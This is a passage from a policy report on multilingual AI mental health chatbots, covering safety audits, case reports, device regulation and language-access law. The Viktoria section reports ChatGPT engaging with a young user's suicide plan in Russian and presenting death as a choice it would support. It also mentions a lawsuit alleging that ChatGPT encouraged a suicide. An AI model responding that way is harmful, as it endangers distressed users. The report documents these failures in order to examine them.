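All three failures concerned self-harm without suicidal thoughts, and Stamatis and colleagues consider them borderline. They report a failure rate of 0.015% of all conversations, which is low mainly because most conversations involved no risk. Of the conversations in which the judge found a real risk, the classifier missed 80 and flagged at most 456, so it missed at least 15%. The model that writes Ash's replies caught 77 of those 80, so most of these users were still offered help.

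In one case, a user had invented a private code of symbols and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The classifier missed the code, but the conversational model interpreted it correctly and gave crisis resources. A model is more likely to lack this ability to interpret indirect language than any other ability in a language it handles badly. A product with the same two layers could therefore be much less safe in Amharic, where both might miss the same message.

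The true failure rate is probably higher, as Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody read the conversations that the judge had passed as harmless. The December result also partly reflects a stricter rule for selecting which conversations psychologists read. They read conversations from September that the judge had flagged in at least one of its four readings, but only those from December that it had flagged in at least three.

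The main text gives no results by language. The crisis service it names is the American 988 line, which suggests that many of the users were in the United States. The audit would probably have counted Ash's reply to Hart as a success because it gave a crisis number, even though that number was useless to him. Still, other companies could repeat this method in any language where they have enough users and clinicians to read the conversations.

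### Surveys, reach and the SAFE-LMH project

Surveys of how common this use is come mostly from a few rich countries. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* puts the share of people who use LLM chatbots for mental health at roughly 25% to 50%. This range can't be used to compare countries because it combines surveys of the general population in Germany and the United Kingdom with surveys of existing chatbot users in the United States. The seven-country survey by Amat-Lefort and colleagues remains the better guide to national differences.

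User counts can reveal demand in places that surveys miss. In Ukraine, a first-aid chatbot called Friend launched on Telegram on the second day of the full-scale invasion and has reached more than 100,000 people in Ukrainian, English and Russian, according to *Preventing common mental health problems in war-affected populations*. Like STARS, it follows a script. The count shows that people wanted help on their phones in a crisis, but it doesn't measure how many felt better.

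In October 2024, Wysa, a company that makes a mental health chatbot, announced SAFE-LMH, a public set of questions for testing LLMs across languages (Wysa, 2024). The set was to have 500 to 800 questions translated into 20 languages, including Arabic, Japanese, Brazilian Portuguese and ten languages of India. Wysa promised a full report after the evaluations.

The choice of languages is a strength, since Marathi, Kannada and Tamil are missing from almost every other test in this field. The design has two weaknesses. Translated questions will contain few local idioms of distress. The project also planned to measure whether models refuse to engage with topics such as suicidal intent, but refusing is often the wrong reply to someone who is suicidal. Developers would find it more useful to have the planned scores for how preventive, empathetic or harmful the other replies are.

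### A conversation in Russian

In November 2025, the BBC's *I wanted ChatGPT to help me* reported on Viktoria, a young Ukrainian who had moved to Poland with her mother at 17, after the invasion. Lonely and homesick, she came to rely on ChatGPT in the summer of 2025 and talked to it in Russian for up to six hours a day. When she began to discuss suicide, the chatbot engaged with her plan and at times presented death as a choice it would support. It did not give emergency contacts, recommend professional help or suggest that she talk to her mother.

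Viktoria did not act on the messages. She showed them to her mother, agreed to see a psychiatrist and told the BBC that her health had improved. OpenAI called the messages heartbreaking and said they came from an earlier version of ChatGPT. It said it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. Its support team told Viktoria's mother that the messages violated its safety standards. Four months after the complaint, the company had not told the family what its review found.

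Because the BBC obtained transcripts, the case is strong evidence that such a failure was possible in a widely used product. One case cannot show how often this happened or that Russian caused it. In the same report, the BBC mentions a Californian couple who are suing OpenAI over their son's death and allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life. Very long conversations are another possible cause, since Weilnhammer and colleagues found that concerning behaviour tended to increase as simulated conversations went on.

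OpenAI could test whether language played a role by translating Viktoria's messages into English and running both versions many times on the model she used. If the failure were much more common in Russian, language would be a likely cause. Outsiders would find this test difficult because they may no longer have access to that model.

Viktoria came from Ukraine, lived in Poland and wrote in Russian, so a product that guessed her country from her language might also have referred her to a service in Russia.

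### Psychiatric records in Denmark

Researchers in Denmark searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one region for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences for 38 of them. The most common problems were delusions (11 patients), suicidal thoughts or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5). The researchers also found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

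The 38 cases among 54,000 patients do not show how often chatbots cause harm, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and the notes of only 126 patients mentioned them. If 5% of the patients had used one, the notes would have recorded only about one user in 20. Dividing 38 by 126 would not give a rate of harm either, because a psychiatrist is more likely to write down a chatbot that fed a delusion than one that helped with an everyday task. The number of entries rose over time, but the researchers attribute part of the increase to greater awareness among staff.

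The records cannot establish cause either. A person who is becoming manic may talk to a chatbot all night because they are already ill, and the chatbot may then make the illness worse. *The Parallel Consultation* makes a similar point about "AI-associated psychosis", a term for delusions that begin or worsen while someone uses a chatbot heavily. This is not an established diagnosis, and case reports can suggest how a chatbot might reinforce a delusion but cannot prove that it did.

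One such report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describes a patient whose doctors saw the chatbot as one of several factors, not the primary cause. It suggests that clinicians ask patients which models they use, how often and for what purpose. Clinicians should also ask which language patients write in. The Danish patients may have used Danish, English or another language, and the published counts are not broken down by language. Unless clinicians start recording the language, even a much larger search of hospital notes will not show whether speakers of some languages come to harm more often.

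## Medical device and AI law

A company that makes a chatbot is better placed than any hospital to find out whether it fails speakers of Russian or Bengali. The law could require the company to check, but few laws do. As of December 2026, general-purpose chatbots and many purpose-built tools fall outside medical device law. Where device law does apply, it requires evidence for the people the device is meant for, but it doesn't state that this means evidence in each language. China, California and New York now require some chatbots to respond to suicidal users, but those laws don't specify whether crisis referral must work in the user's language.

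### How intended purpose separates a device from a wellness app

Whether software is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. Two apps could use the same model and teach the same breathing exercise. If one company offers its app for everyday stress and the other as a treatment for panic disorder, only the second app is likely to be a medical device.

In the United States, the devices regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) include products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease or other condition. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) explains that the agency judges intent from the company's statements about the product, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. A disclaimer in the app store therefore does not automatically keep a product from being regulated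 as a device.

American law does not treat software as a medical device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to any disease or condition. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) guidance explains how the agency interprets this exclusion. According to Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026), the FDA's examples of wellness claims include promoting relaxation and managing stress. The FDA also chooses not to regulate some low-risk software that does meet the definition of a device, such as an app that offers a "skill of the day" to patients with a psychiatric diagnosis when their anxiety rises.

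A general-purpose chatbot usually falls outside medical device law because its maker offers it for any topic. If someone uses ChatGPT to cope with depression, that is the user's purpose and not necessarily OpenAI's. The recitals of the EU's Medical Device Regulation similarly exclude general-purpose software, even when people use it in healthcare. As a result, device law places the fewest duties on the makers of the products with the most users in distress, in the most languages.

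People disagree about whether this line makes sense for mental health. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records both sides of the debate at a public meeting in November 2025. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, argued that well-designed wellness chatbots are low-risk and need no prescriptive new rules. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research nonprofit, replied in effect that the categories overlap, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis.

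Slingshot's own data support Zuckerman on this point. The company later audited real conversations with Ash and found users at risk of suicide or self-harm, so people in danger do use the app even though it is labelled a wellness product.

### The FDA since November 2025

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts whose advice does not bind the agency, met in November 2025. Its chair ruled general-purpose chatbots out of scope at the start. The FDA asked the committee about a hypothetical product, an LLM that a doctor prescribes to adults with major depression who are not in therapy.

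The FDA's questions didn't mention the user's language, but its Digital Health Advisory Committee listed language and literacy among the ways the product could treat people unequally. Members also wanted companies to report false-negative rates (miss rates) for safety events and to compare the product with something better than a waiting list. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds that trial participants should resemble real patients, that labels should include crisis information, and that developers could add a one-tap button that connects the user to emergency help.

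The committee was more worried about selling such a product without a prescription, and most worried about one that would diagnose and treat several conditions on its own. Prescriptions also matter for language, because a doctor prescribing an app tested only in English can tell whether the patient speaks English, whereas an app store usually cannot.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices of all kinds. According to the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page, the paper is not guidance, even in draft, and changes no policy. It was open for comment until 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500 comments with competing advice. In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the law firm Covington expects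 formal policy to take months or years. It also points out that the paper doesn't settle which generative AI functions are devices, which most makers of mental health chatbots need to know.

The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices is still the best indication of what evidence the agency may want. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a grid that rates each function by how independently the software acts, from supplying information to acting on its own, and by how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong answer. A suggested breathing exercise would presumably rank low on both. Telling a suicidal person that they can safely wait until Monday would rank much higher, and adding "talk to your doctor" would not make the advice less directive. The FDA would also look at how a conversation develops, because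 a chat that begins with general information can drift into telling someone what to do.

A company would then test the finished product, not just the model inside it, on up to ten kinds of ability. Three of them bear directly on language:

- Safety testing covers whether the product recognises an emergency and how soon it escalates. Escalating too often counts as a failure too.
- Communication testing covers empathy and whether people with different levels of health literacy can understand the replies.
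- Subgroup testing covers differences between demographic groups, dialects, accents and literacy levels.

Innolitics does not list whole languages as subgroups, but it would make little sense to test a product on regional accents and not on languages such as Bengali. After these tests, the company would confirm the results with real or simulated patients. The methods range from running the product on past cases to a randomised trial, which not every product would need.

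The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies get devices authorised, has campaigned for this since 2024. It argues that a trial tests one version of a product at one moment, while monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. At the November meeting, Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen disagreed, saying the FDA too often approves products first and looks for problems later.

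For languages with few users, Abrams has the stronger case. Suppose an app handles 100,000 conversations a week, 500 of them in Bengali, and clinicians read a random 1% of the total. They would read about five Bengali conversations a week. If 2% of those involved a risk of suicide, they would see one about every ten weeks, and it could take them years to notice that the app misses a third of such conversations. Monitoring could work better if clinicians read a larger share of the Bengali conversations, but a company has to decide to do that.

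*Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), an article from an app company, reports that the FDA's list of 1,614 authorised AI devices included no generative AI product for a mental health condition in September 2026. The FDA has authorised some digital treatments that are not conversational AI, and in December 2025 it cleared one narrow LLM product outside mental health, UpDoc. Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, supervised by clinicians. A mental health tool built this way would be easier to extend to another language, because the treatment steps would stay the same and testers could concentrate on whether the software understands the user.

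### State laws on AI therapy and companion chatbots

American states have moved faster than the FDA, and their laws do not depend on whether a product is a device. Five took effect between May 2025 and January 2026:

| State | In effect since | Main rule | Response to suicide risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | May 2025 | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and suppliers may not sell users' health information | Part of an optional written policy that can give the supplier a legal defence |
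| Nevada | July 2025 | Companies may not claim that their AI can provide mental health care | No specific duty |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and AI may not conduct it for them | No specific duty |
| New York | November 2025 | AI companions must remind users that they are not human | Must detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service |
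| California (SB 243) | January 2026 | Companion chatbots must disclose that they are AI where a user could be misled | Must have a published protocol, including referral to a crisis service |

Other states added chatbot laws in 2026. Just Security describes state law as fragmented and centred on protecting children and preventing suicide.

The Illinois and Nevada laws avoid the language problem by restricting the product. In Illinois, a company can't lawfully offer an AI therapist in any language. But both laws target services that present themselves as therapy, so a Polish speaker in Chicago can still describe a panic attack to a general-purpose chatbot.

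California and New York regulate companion chatbots, which sustain something like a relationship with the user. Their definitions could cover a general-purpose chatbot that remembers its users and talks about their feelings, although companies may dispute this. Neither law requires the crisis referral or the crisis service itself to be in the user's language. An operator that shows a Korean speaker an English banner with the 988 number could argue that it has complied. However, New York's duty to detect suicidal thoughts makes no exception for Korean, so a chatbot that can detect them only in English is hard to reconcile with the law.

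From July 2027, California operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. A single total will show little about differences between languages. If a chatbot refers 10,000 users and almost none of them wrote in Korean, the state will not know whether few Korean speakers were in danger or the chatbot missed them. Reporting referrals and user numbers for each language would at least show which languages have unusually low referral rates and may need investigation.

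### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, places software in class I (lowest risk), IIa, IIb or III (highest). Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally class IIa. It moves up to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen someone's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An app that estimates suicide risk for a clinician could therefore be in a high class, while one that only delivers exercises may be class I. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product. The European Commission proposed revising the regulation, including this classification rule, in December 2025.

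The regulation's language rule concerns the label and instructions, which the manufacturer must supply in the official EU language or languages that each member state chooses. An app sold in Italy needs instructions in Italian even if its chatbot works only in English. If the chatbot also supports Bengali, the manufacturer doesn't need to provide Bengali instructions, because Bengali is not an official EU language.

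Manufacturers must have enough clinical data to show that the device is safe and performs as intended under normal conditions of use, and they must keep their clinical evaluation up to date. This duty is general, but a reasonable reading is that English data alone should not be enough if Bengali speakers are among the intended users. A notified body could still accept English data alone.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to an explicit rule. It treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs assessment by a notified body. Developers of high-risk systems must use training and test data that reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural and functional setting in which people will use the system. Where appropriate, the instructions for use must also state how well the system performs for specific groups. A company offering a service in Bengali could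 hardly meet both requirements with English data alone.

These duties do not apply yet. The Act set August 2027 as their start date for AI in medical devices, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay to as late as August 2028. Once in force, the duties will still not cover many tools used for mental health support. A class I app does not need assessment by a notified body, so it is not high-risk under the medical device route, and neither is a general-purpose chatbot that falls outside device law. The Act requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and since February 2025 it has banned manipulative systems that cause significant harm, but neither rule requires a working crisis referral.

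### The United Kingdom and Australia

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published guidance in February 2025 on when digital mental health technology is a medical device, which depends on both its intended purpose and what the software does. A digital leaflet about depression is not a device, but software that processes a user's answers to recommend treatment probably is. Great Britain's rules still derive from an older EU directive, under which a mental health app can more easily fall into class I than under the current EU regulation, which Northern Ireland follows. The manufacturer of a class I app can declare that it complies without an outside assessment.

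The information supplied with a device in Great Britain must be in English. As in the EU, the manufacturer needs clinical evidence for the purpose and users it has defined, but the rules on that evidence do not single out language. The MHRA advises manufacturers to define the intended users precisely, which gives it a way to ask about language. A manufacturer that writes "adults with depression" claims a much wider group than one that writes "adults with depression who are fluent in English".

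Australia took a more permissive approach. In 2021 it excluded some digital mental health tools from device regulation, provided they follow established clinical guidelines that the user can see. A scripted course of cognitive behavioural therapy can meet that condition, but the maker of an LLM tool would find it harder to show that every reply follows the guidelines, particularly in a language in which nobody has tested the tool.

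### China's rules on human-like interaction

China regulates emotional chatbots as a separate category. Its interim measures took effect on 15 July 2026, as Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, including emotional care and support. Calling a product a wellness app does not exempt it. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the exclusions, which include customer service, work assistants and services that answer factual questions. Whether the measures cover a general-purpose chatbot could therefore depend on how it behaves.

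The crisis duty is stronger than any in the American laws above. If a user shows extreme emotions, the provider must produce calming content and encourage them to seek help. If the provider detects a threat to life, such as an intention to commit suicide, it must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The provider must collect these contact details at registration.

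Calling a user's emergency contact partly solves the problem of helplines without staff who speak the user's language, since a Tibetan speaker's contact probably speaks Tibetan. However, some users may hide suicidal thoughts if they know that the provider will call a family member.

The duty also depends on detecting danger, and Latham & Watkins mention no requirement to detect it equally well in every language. A provider whose classifier works only in Mandarin will seldom contact anyone about a message in Uyghur. The required safety assessment might reveal this problem, because it must cover how the provider identifies and responds to extreme situations. Providers must complete the assessment before launch, when new technology significantly changes the service, and when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check that they have.

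The fines are small for a large company, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) for violations that endanger life and cause harm. The power to suspend a service or stop it from registering new users is probably a greater deterrent. The measures apply to services for the public in China, and Latham & Watkins thinks they are unlikely to apply to providers abroad.

### An English-tested app adds Bengali

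Suppose regulators have authorised an app that uses an LLM to treat depression, based on an English-language trial. The company that makes it now wants to offer it in Bengali in New York, Rome and London. The United States has not authorised any such app.

Translating the label and proving that the app works are separate tasks. A professional translator could produce a flawless Bengali leaflet in a week, and the app might still miss half of the Bengali speakers who mention suicide indirectly. The rules on labels are specific, while those on performance are general:

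| | Label and instructions | Evidence that the app works in Bengali | Crisis referral in Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| US (FDA) | English. If the company adds any Bengali, all the required information must appear in Bengali too | No explicit rule, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission | No explicit rule. The FDA could require crisis information as a condition of authorisation |
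| New York and California | Disclosure that the chatbot is AI | None | Referral required if the app counts as a companion, but not explicitly in Bengali |
| EU (Italy) | Italian | Clinical evaluation must cover the intended users. The AI Act's data rules will add to this if the app is high-risk | No explicit rule |
| UK | English | Clinical evaluation must cover the intended users | No explicit rule |
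| China, if the app were offered there | Disclosure that the chatbot is AI | No explicit rule. A new safety assessment only if the change is significant or another trigger applies | Provider must contact the emergency contact, with no language specified |

In the United States, the company would first have to judge whether adding Bengali could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It might reasonably decide that the change would not do so for a scripted app with a carefully checked translation, but that conclusion would be hard to defend for an LLM. The FDA already considers that moving a device from prescription to over-the-counter sale would typically need a new submission because ordinary users need different instructions from professionals, and a change of language arguably alters more than the instructions.

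The company could also submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA. A manufacturer uses the plan to describe future changes and how it will test them, and the agency reviews it along with the original product. The plan might commit the company to releasing a Bengali version only once the app's miss rate for suicide risk in Bengali is no more than a few percentage points above the English rate. This would be the clearest way in current American law to turn a general duty into a test for a particular language, but it would work only if the FDA agreed that the Bengali version had the same intended use.

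Model updates would need careful testing too. Most multilingual mental health apps will rely on another company's model, and an update could improve the replies in English while making them worse in Bengali. The FDA's discussion paper raises the possibility of repeating the original tests after each change. If those tests were only in English, the app's developer could pass them every time without learning that the Bengali replies had become worse.

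In Rome, the company would update its clinical evaluation and, if the app is class IIa or above, check whether its notified body must approve the change. In London, it would update the same evidence, possibly without outside review. It could lawfully give its Bengali-speaking users instructions in Italian in Rome and in English in London. In Illinois, the state's ban on AI therapy might prevent the company from offering the app at all, though it is unclear how the ban would apply to a prescription product authorised by the FDA.

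The best argument against strict evidence rules for each language is that if they make it too expensive for the tested, authorised app to add Bengali, Bengali speakers will use an untested one. A competitor that sells a wellness chatbot could add Bengali and 50 other languages on the same day without asking any device regulator. But if the authorised app could add Bengali without evidence, its official approval would mean little to Bengali speakers. Requiring a modest safety test in each language, and new trials only if that test finds a problem, would avoid most of the cost.

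The company might support only English and state on the label that the app is for English speakers. That would be enough for a scripted app, but an LLM will usually reply in Bengali to someone who writes in Bengali. The company would therefore have to block those replies or accept that people will use the app in a language it has never tested. Even if it blocks them, a user may switch to Bengali when they are most distressed, so an English-only app still needs to recognise a crisis in other languages and direct the person to help.

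## Language-access law and clinical guidance

A company can often sell a wellness chatbot without being subject to medical device law, but a hospital that gives the chatbot to its patients must still obey anti-discrimination law. In the United States, that law has specific rules on machine translation and on AI that supports clinical decisions. British equality law is less specific but also covers private companies. Health and professional bodies have issued guidance, most of it advisory.

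### Who Section 1557 binds

Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act (2010) bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set out the detailed rules in *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024). National origin includes the linguistic characteristics of a national origin group, so a clinic that serves Bengali speakers worse because of their language may be breaking the law.

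Section 1557's duties depend on federal health funding. A hospital that takes Medicaid payments must comply in everything it does, while a company that sells an app to the public without such funding does not have to. The law does not entitle a Bengali speaker in New York to a good reply when she uses ChatGPT at home, but if her clinic uses a chatbot built on the same model for intake, the clinic is responsible for how well it works in Bengali.

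The clinic must take reasonable steps to give each patient with limited English "meaningful access" to its services. Any language help it provides must be free, accurate and timely. When HHS investigates, it gives substantial weight to how important the communication was to the patient, so a mistake in a suicide assessment would count for much more than one in parking directions.

Section 1557 and HHS's older civil rights rules prohibit both intentional and unintentional discrimination against people with limited English, according to the National Health Law Program, an advocacy group. The ban on unintentional discrimination matters because few clinics set out to treat Bengali speakers, for example, badly. This protection has weakened in practice because an executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unintentional discrimination. Patients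 probably can't enforce the ban themselves by suing. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals cannot sue over unintentional discrimination under Title VI, the civil rights law whose enforcement mechanisms Section 1557 uses for claims of national-origin discrimination.

### Human review of machine translation

Since 2024, a provider that uses machine translation has needed a qualified human translator to review the result if the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access, if accuracy is essential, or if the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language. A consent form for an antidepressant probably meets all three conditions, while a notice about visiting hours may meet none. *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a nonbinding letter from HHS, advises providers to warn patients that machine translations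 of such notices may contain errors.

During the public consultation on the rule, one respondent pointed to a state health department's website on which "the vaccine is not required" had been translated into Spanish as "the vaccine is not necessary". Insurers and some providers replied that machine translation could save money. HHS concluded that the technology still carried significant potential for error, and promised to revisit the rule as the technology improved. Translation models have improved a great deal since then, but the rule still requires hospitals to pay for the same review, however accurate their software is.

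HHS allows for emergencies. If a paramedic has to treat someone at once and no other language help is available, a translation app may be reasonable while a colleague looks for an interpreter. A qualified translator must then check the translation as soon as practicable.

When a patient needs interpreting, the rule requires the provider to offer a qualified interpreter. Its definition describes a person with proven proficiency who follows professional ethics and preserves the "tone, sentiment, and emotional level" of what the speaker said. Outside emergencies, a psychiatrist who types questions into a translation app at a first appointment would therefore usually be breaking the rule, unless the patient had turned down an interpreter. The rule also bans using children as interpreters except as a stopgap in an emergency.

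### Whether a chatbot's reply is a translation

The rule defines machine translation as instant, automated, text-based translation without help or review from a qualified human translator. HHS reads this definition as covering speech too. Whether a chatbot's reply fits the definition depends on how the chatbot produces it.

The easiest case is fixed text, such as a consent form, a depression questionnaire, a crisis banner or the whole script of a rule-based chatbot. If it was machine-translated, a qualified translator can review it before release and after each change.

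If a chatbot writes its replies in English and then translates them, the patient receives machine translation under any reading of the rule. Replies to a distressed patient will often meet at least one of the three conditions for review, but a translator has no time to review a reply that the patient reads two seconds later. Taken literally, the rule bars a federally funded clinic from using this design for anything important, except in an emergency.

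A chatbot that writes its reply directly in Bengali has no source text to translate, so its replies probably fall outside the definition. The clinic would then not need a human translator to review each reply. It would still owe the patient meaningful access, and HHS could argue that the chatbot is a form of language assistance and therefore has to be accurate.

This result is odd because the patient sees a Bengali reply in both cases and can't tell which design produced it. Translating through English sometimes works better, as it did for the small model that read Korean psychiatric notes, so a clinic could avoid the review requirement by switching to a worse design. A better rule would be based on how often the product's replies are wrong or unsafe in Bengali, whichever design it uses.

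Many products also write an English summary of the conversation for the clinician. If a patient wrote in Shona that he was "thinking too much" and the summary says "overthinking", the chatbot has translated non-literal language in a setting where accuracy is essential. The clinician usually reads the summary later, so a translator could review it before anyone acts on it. If a clinic has little money for translators, reviewing summaries is probably a better use of the translators' time than reading old chat replies.

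### Tools that support clinical decisions

The Section 1557 rules also cover "patient care decision support tools", meaning any automated or non-automated tool that a provider uses to support clinical decision-making. HHS confirmed that this includes AI, whether it assists a clinician or acts autonomously. Scheduling and billing software is not covered if it does not affect clinical decisions. A model that rates suicide risk from a patient's messages is clearly covered. A self-help chatbot is harder to classify, but one used to decide whether to alert a clinician is at least close to the screening and risk assessment tools that HHS lists.

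Under Section 1557, providers must not discriminate through patient care decision support tools. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, national origin or another protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The duties to identify tools and reduce risk have applied since 1 May 2025, the compliance date given in McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools, anti-discrimination compliance* (2025).

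HHS had older algorithms in mind, such as a kidney function formula that adjusted its result for black patients. A hospital can find and remove the race variable in that formula. An LLM has no variable for national origin, but the language of a message, such as Bengali, is a strong clue to the writer's origins. HHS does not require providers to track down every tool that measures a protected characteristic indirectly, because there would be too many. It does tell them to be careful with tools known to do so, and the general ban on discrimination still applies.

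HHS expects a hospital that knows, or should know, that a tool could discriminate to consult public sources or question the developer. It lists peer-reviewed studies, professional associations and news reports among the places where a hospital might learn of a problem. Published research on language gaps could therefore have legal consequences. Once a study shows that a model underrates depression in Chinese, a hospital that uses that model with Chinese-speaking patients will find it harder to claim that it didn't know. The case against the hospital is weaker if the study tested an older version of the model, as most studies did.

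The rule does not require providers to obtain the developer's training data or tell patients which tools they use. HHS judges each complaint separately and may consider the provider's size, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer disclosed and whether the provider has a process for evaluating tools. A large hospital would have to do more than a small clinic. No specific miss rate, or difference in miss rate between languages, automatically counts as a violation.

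### What remains in force, and how HHS has enforced it

In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rules, but only to the extent that they extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity, according to an HHS notice in the Federal Register (2026). The other provisions remain in force, including those on translation and decision support tools, which were still in the regulations in July 2026.

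HHS can investigate complaints, negotiate an agreement and, as a last resort, begin to cut off federal funds. Its recent public cases mostly concern communication with deaf people rather than with people who speak limited English. In February it announced an agreement with a Delaware health system after a complaint from a deaf person (HHS, 2026), and in September it announced another with a Pennsylvania hospital that had treated a deaf patient in its emergency department (HHS, 2026).

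The case closest to mental health involved San Juan Capestrano, a psychiatric hospital in Puerto Rico. Disability Insider reports that HHS found in 2024 that the hospital had failed to provide a qualified sign language interpreter for a court-ordered psychiatric evaluation. HHS and the hospital reached a settlement, announced in April 2026. These cases rest on disability law, which requires communication with deaf patients to be as effective as communication with anyone else, a stricter standard than the "reasonable steps" owed to patients with limited English.

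HHS has also acted on spoken languages, for example through an agreement with Yale New Haven Hospital included in its *Enforcement Success Stories Involving Persons with Limited English Proficiency*. For decision support tools, the best precedent is from the COVID-19 pandemic, when HHS investigated state guidelines for rationing hospital care and six states revised theirs. Those guidelines were public, so investigators could read them. To show that a chatbot misses suicidal patients more often in Bengali, investigators would have to test it or obtain its records, and a patient whose message it missed may never learn that they had grounds to complain.

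### The Equality Act and the NHS

Britain's Equality Act 2010 doesn't list language as a protected characteristic, but it protects race, which includes nationality and ethnic or national origins. It also bans indirect discrimination, where a practice that applies to everyone puts one group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. Offering a chatbot that works badly in Polish could be indirect discrimination, because most people who need it in Polish are of Polish origin.

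The Act applies to anyone who provides a service to the public, with or without state funding. It therefore covers a company that sells a wellness app in Britain, whereas Section 1557 does not cover the company's American counterpart. A user can sue the company for indirect discrimination. The company could defend itself by showing that its approach was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. It might argue that it limited the app to English because it could not yet make other languages safe. That defence is much weaker for a company that advertises Polish support without having tested it.

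Public bodies, including NHS trusts, must also have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition software without satisfying itself that the software was free of racial or sex bias. The force had failed to do so partly because the manufacturer kept details of its training data secret, but the court ruled that commercial secrecy did not excuse the failure. An NHS trust that bought an LLM tool without asking how well it worked in its patients' languages would be in a similar position. The British duty goes further than the American rule, under which a hospital may generally buy a tool without asking about its training data. However, it requires only proper enquiries and does not set a standard that the tool must meet.

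NHS England's 2018 guidance for commissioners of interpreting in primary care is more direct about translation than Section 1557. It advises against automated services such as Google Translate because nobody can assure their quality, and calls for professional interpreters at no cost to the patient. But it is only guidance for commissioners, so a GP who uses an app against this advice faces no automatic penalty. Mösko notes that many countries lack even limits comparable to the American ones on using relatives and children as interpreters.

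### What health bodies and professional associations ask for

In January 2024, WHO published guidance on large multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text. Its more than 40 recommendations for governments, developers and healthcare providers do not bind companies unless a government makes them law. The most useful one for language is that governments should require independent audits after a model's large-scale release, with results published by type of user, for example by age, race or disability. A government would need to add language to that list if it wanted the audits to show where models work less well in some languages than in others.

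WHO has also faced the problem as a developer. In April 2024 it released S.A.R.A.H., a generative AI chatbot for health promotion that covers topics including mental health in eight languages. WHO called it a prototype and warned that its answers might not always be accurate. The warning is honest, but French or Arabic speakers cannot tell from it whether the answers are less accurate in their language than in English.

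The American Psychological Association issued a health advisory on generative AI chatbots and wellness apps in November 2025. It advises against relying on them as a substitute for care from a qualified professional, and calls for safeguards for young and vulnerable users, protection against algorithmic bias and more rigorous research, including randomised trials. It addresses culture mainly in terms of bias, since a model trained on unrepresentative data may serve some groups worse. The advisory is not legally binding, so a company that ignores it risks only damage to its reputation.

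The association's Ethics Code is older, more specific and easier to enforce. It requires psychologists to use assessment instruments whose validity and reliability have been established for the population being tested, or to describe the limits of their results if that evidence doesn't exist. They must also choose methods suited to the person's language preference and competence. A psychologist who scored depression in Bengali using an LLM validated only in English, and didn't disclose this in the report, would have trouble defending the assessment. The association can expel members who violate the code, and many state licensing boards apply it, but it binds only psychologists and doesn't cover a company that uses the same tool.

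Psychiatry's most concrete guidance on culture is the Cultural Formulation Interview, which the American Psychiatric Association published for clinicians with DSM-5 in 2013. One of its 16 questions is about how patients would describe their problem to family or friends, which gives them a chance to use an idiom of distress that a symptom checklist would miss. A developer could have a chatbot ask these questions, but the answer would be of little use if the model didn't recognise the idiom. Mösko warns that even between people, the interview works poorly without good language support, because patients may keep their answers short out of shame at how they speak.

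In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) tells clinicians not to use risk assessment tools or scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to sort people into low, medium and high risk for that purpose. An LLM that assigned such levels equally well in English and Urdu would conflict with the guideline, even though it would be fair by most definitions. A tool that flags a message so that a clinician talks to the patient fits the guideline more easily. In its evidence standards framework for digital health products, NICE also asks companies to consider health inequalities and reduce bias. Neither document is legally binding, but NHS staff have to take NICE guidelines into account, and buyers can make the framework a condition of a contract.

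### Validation without a number

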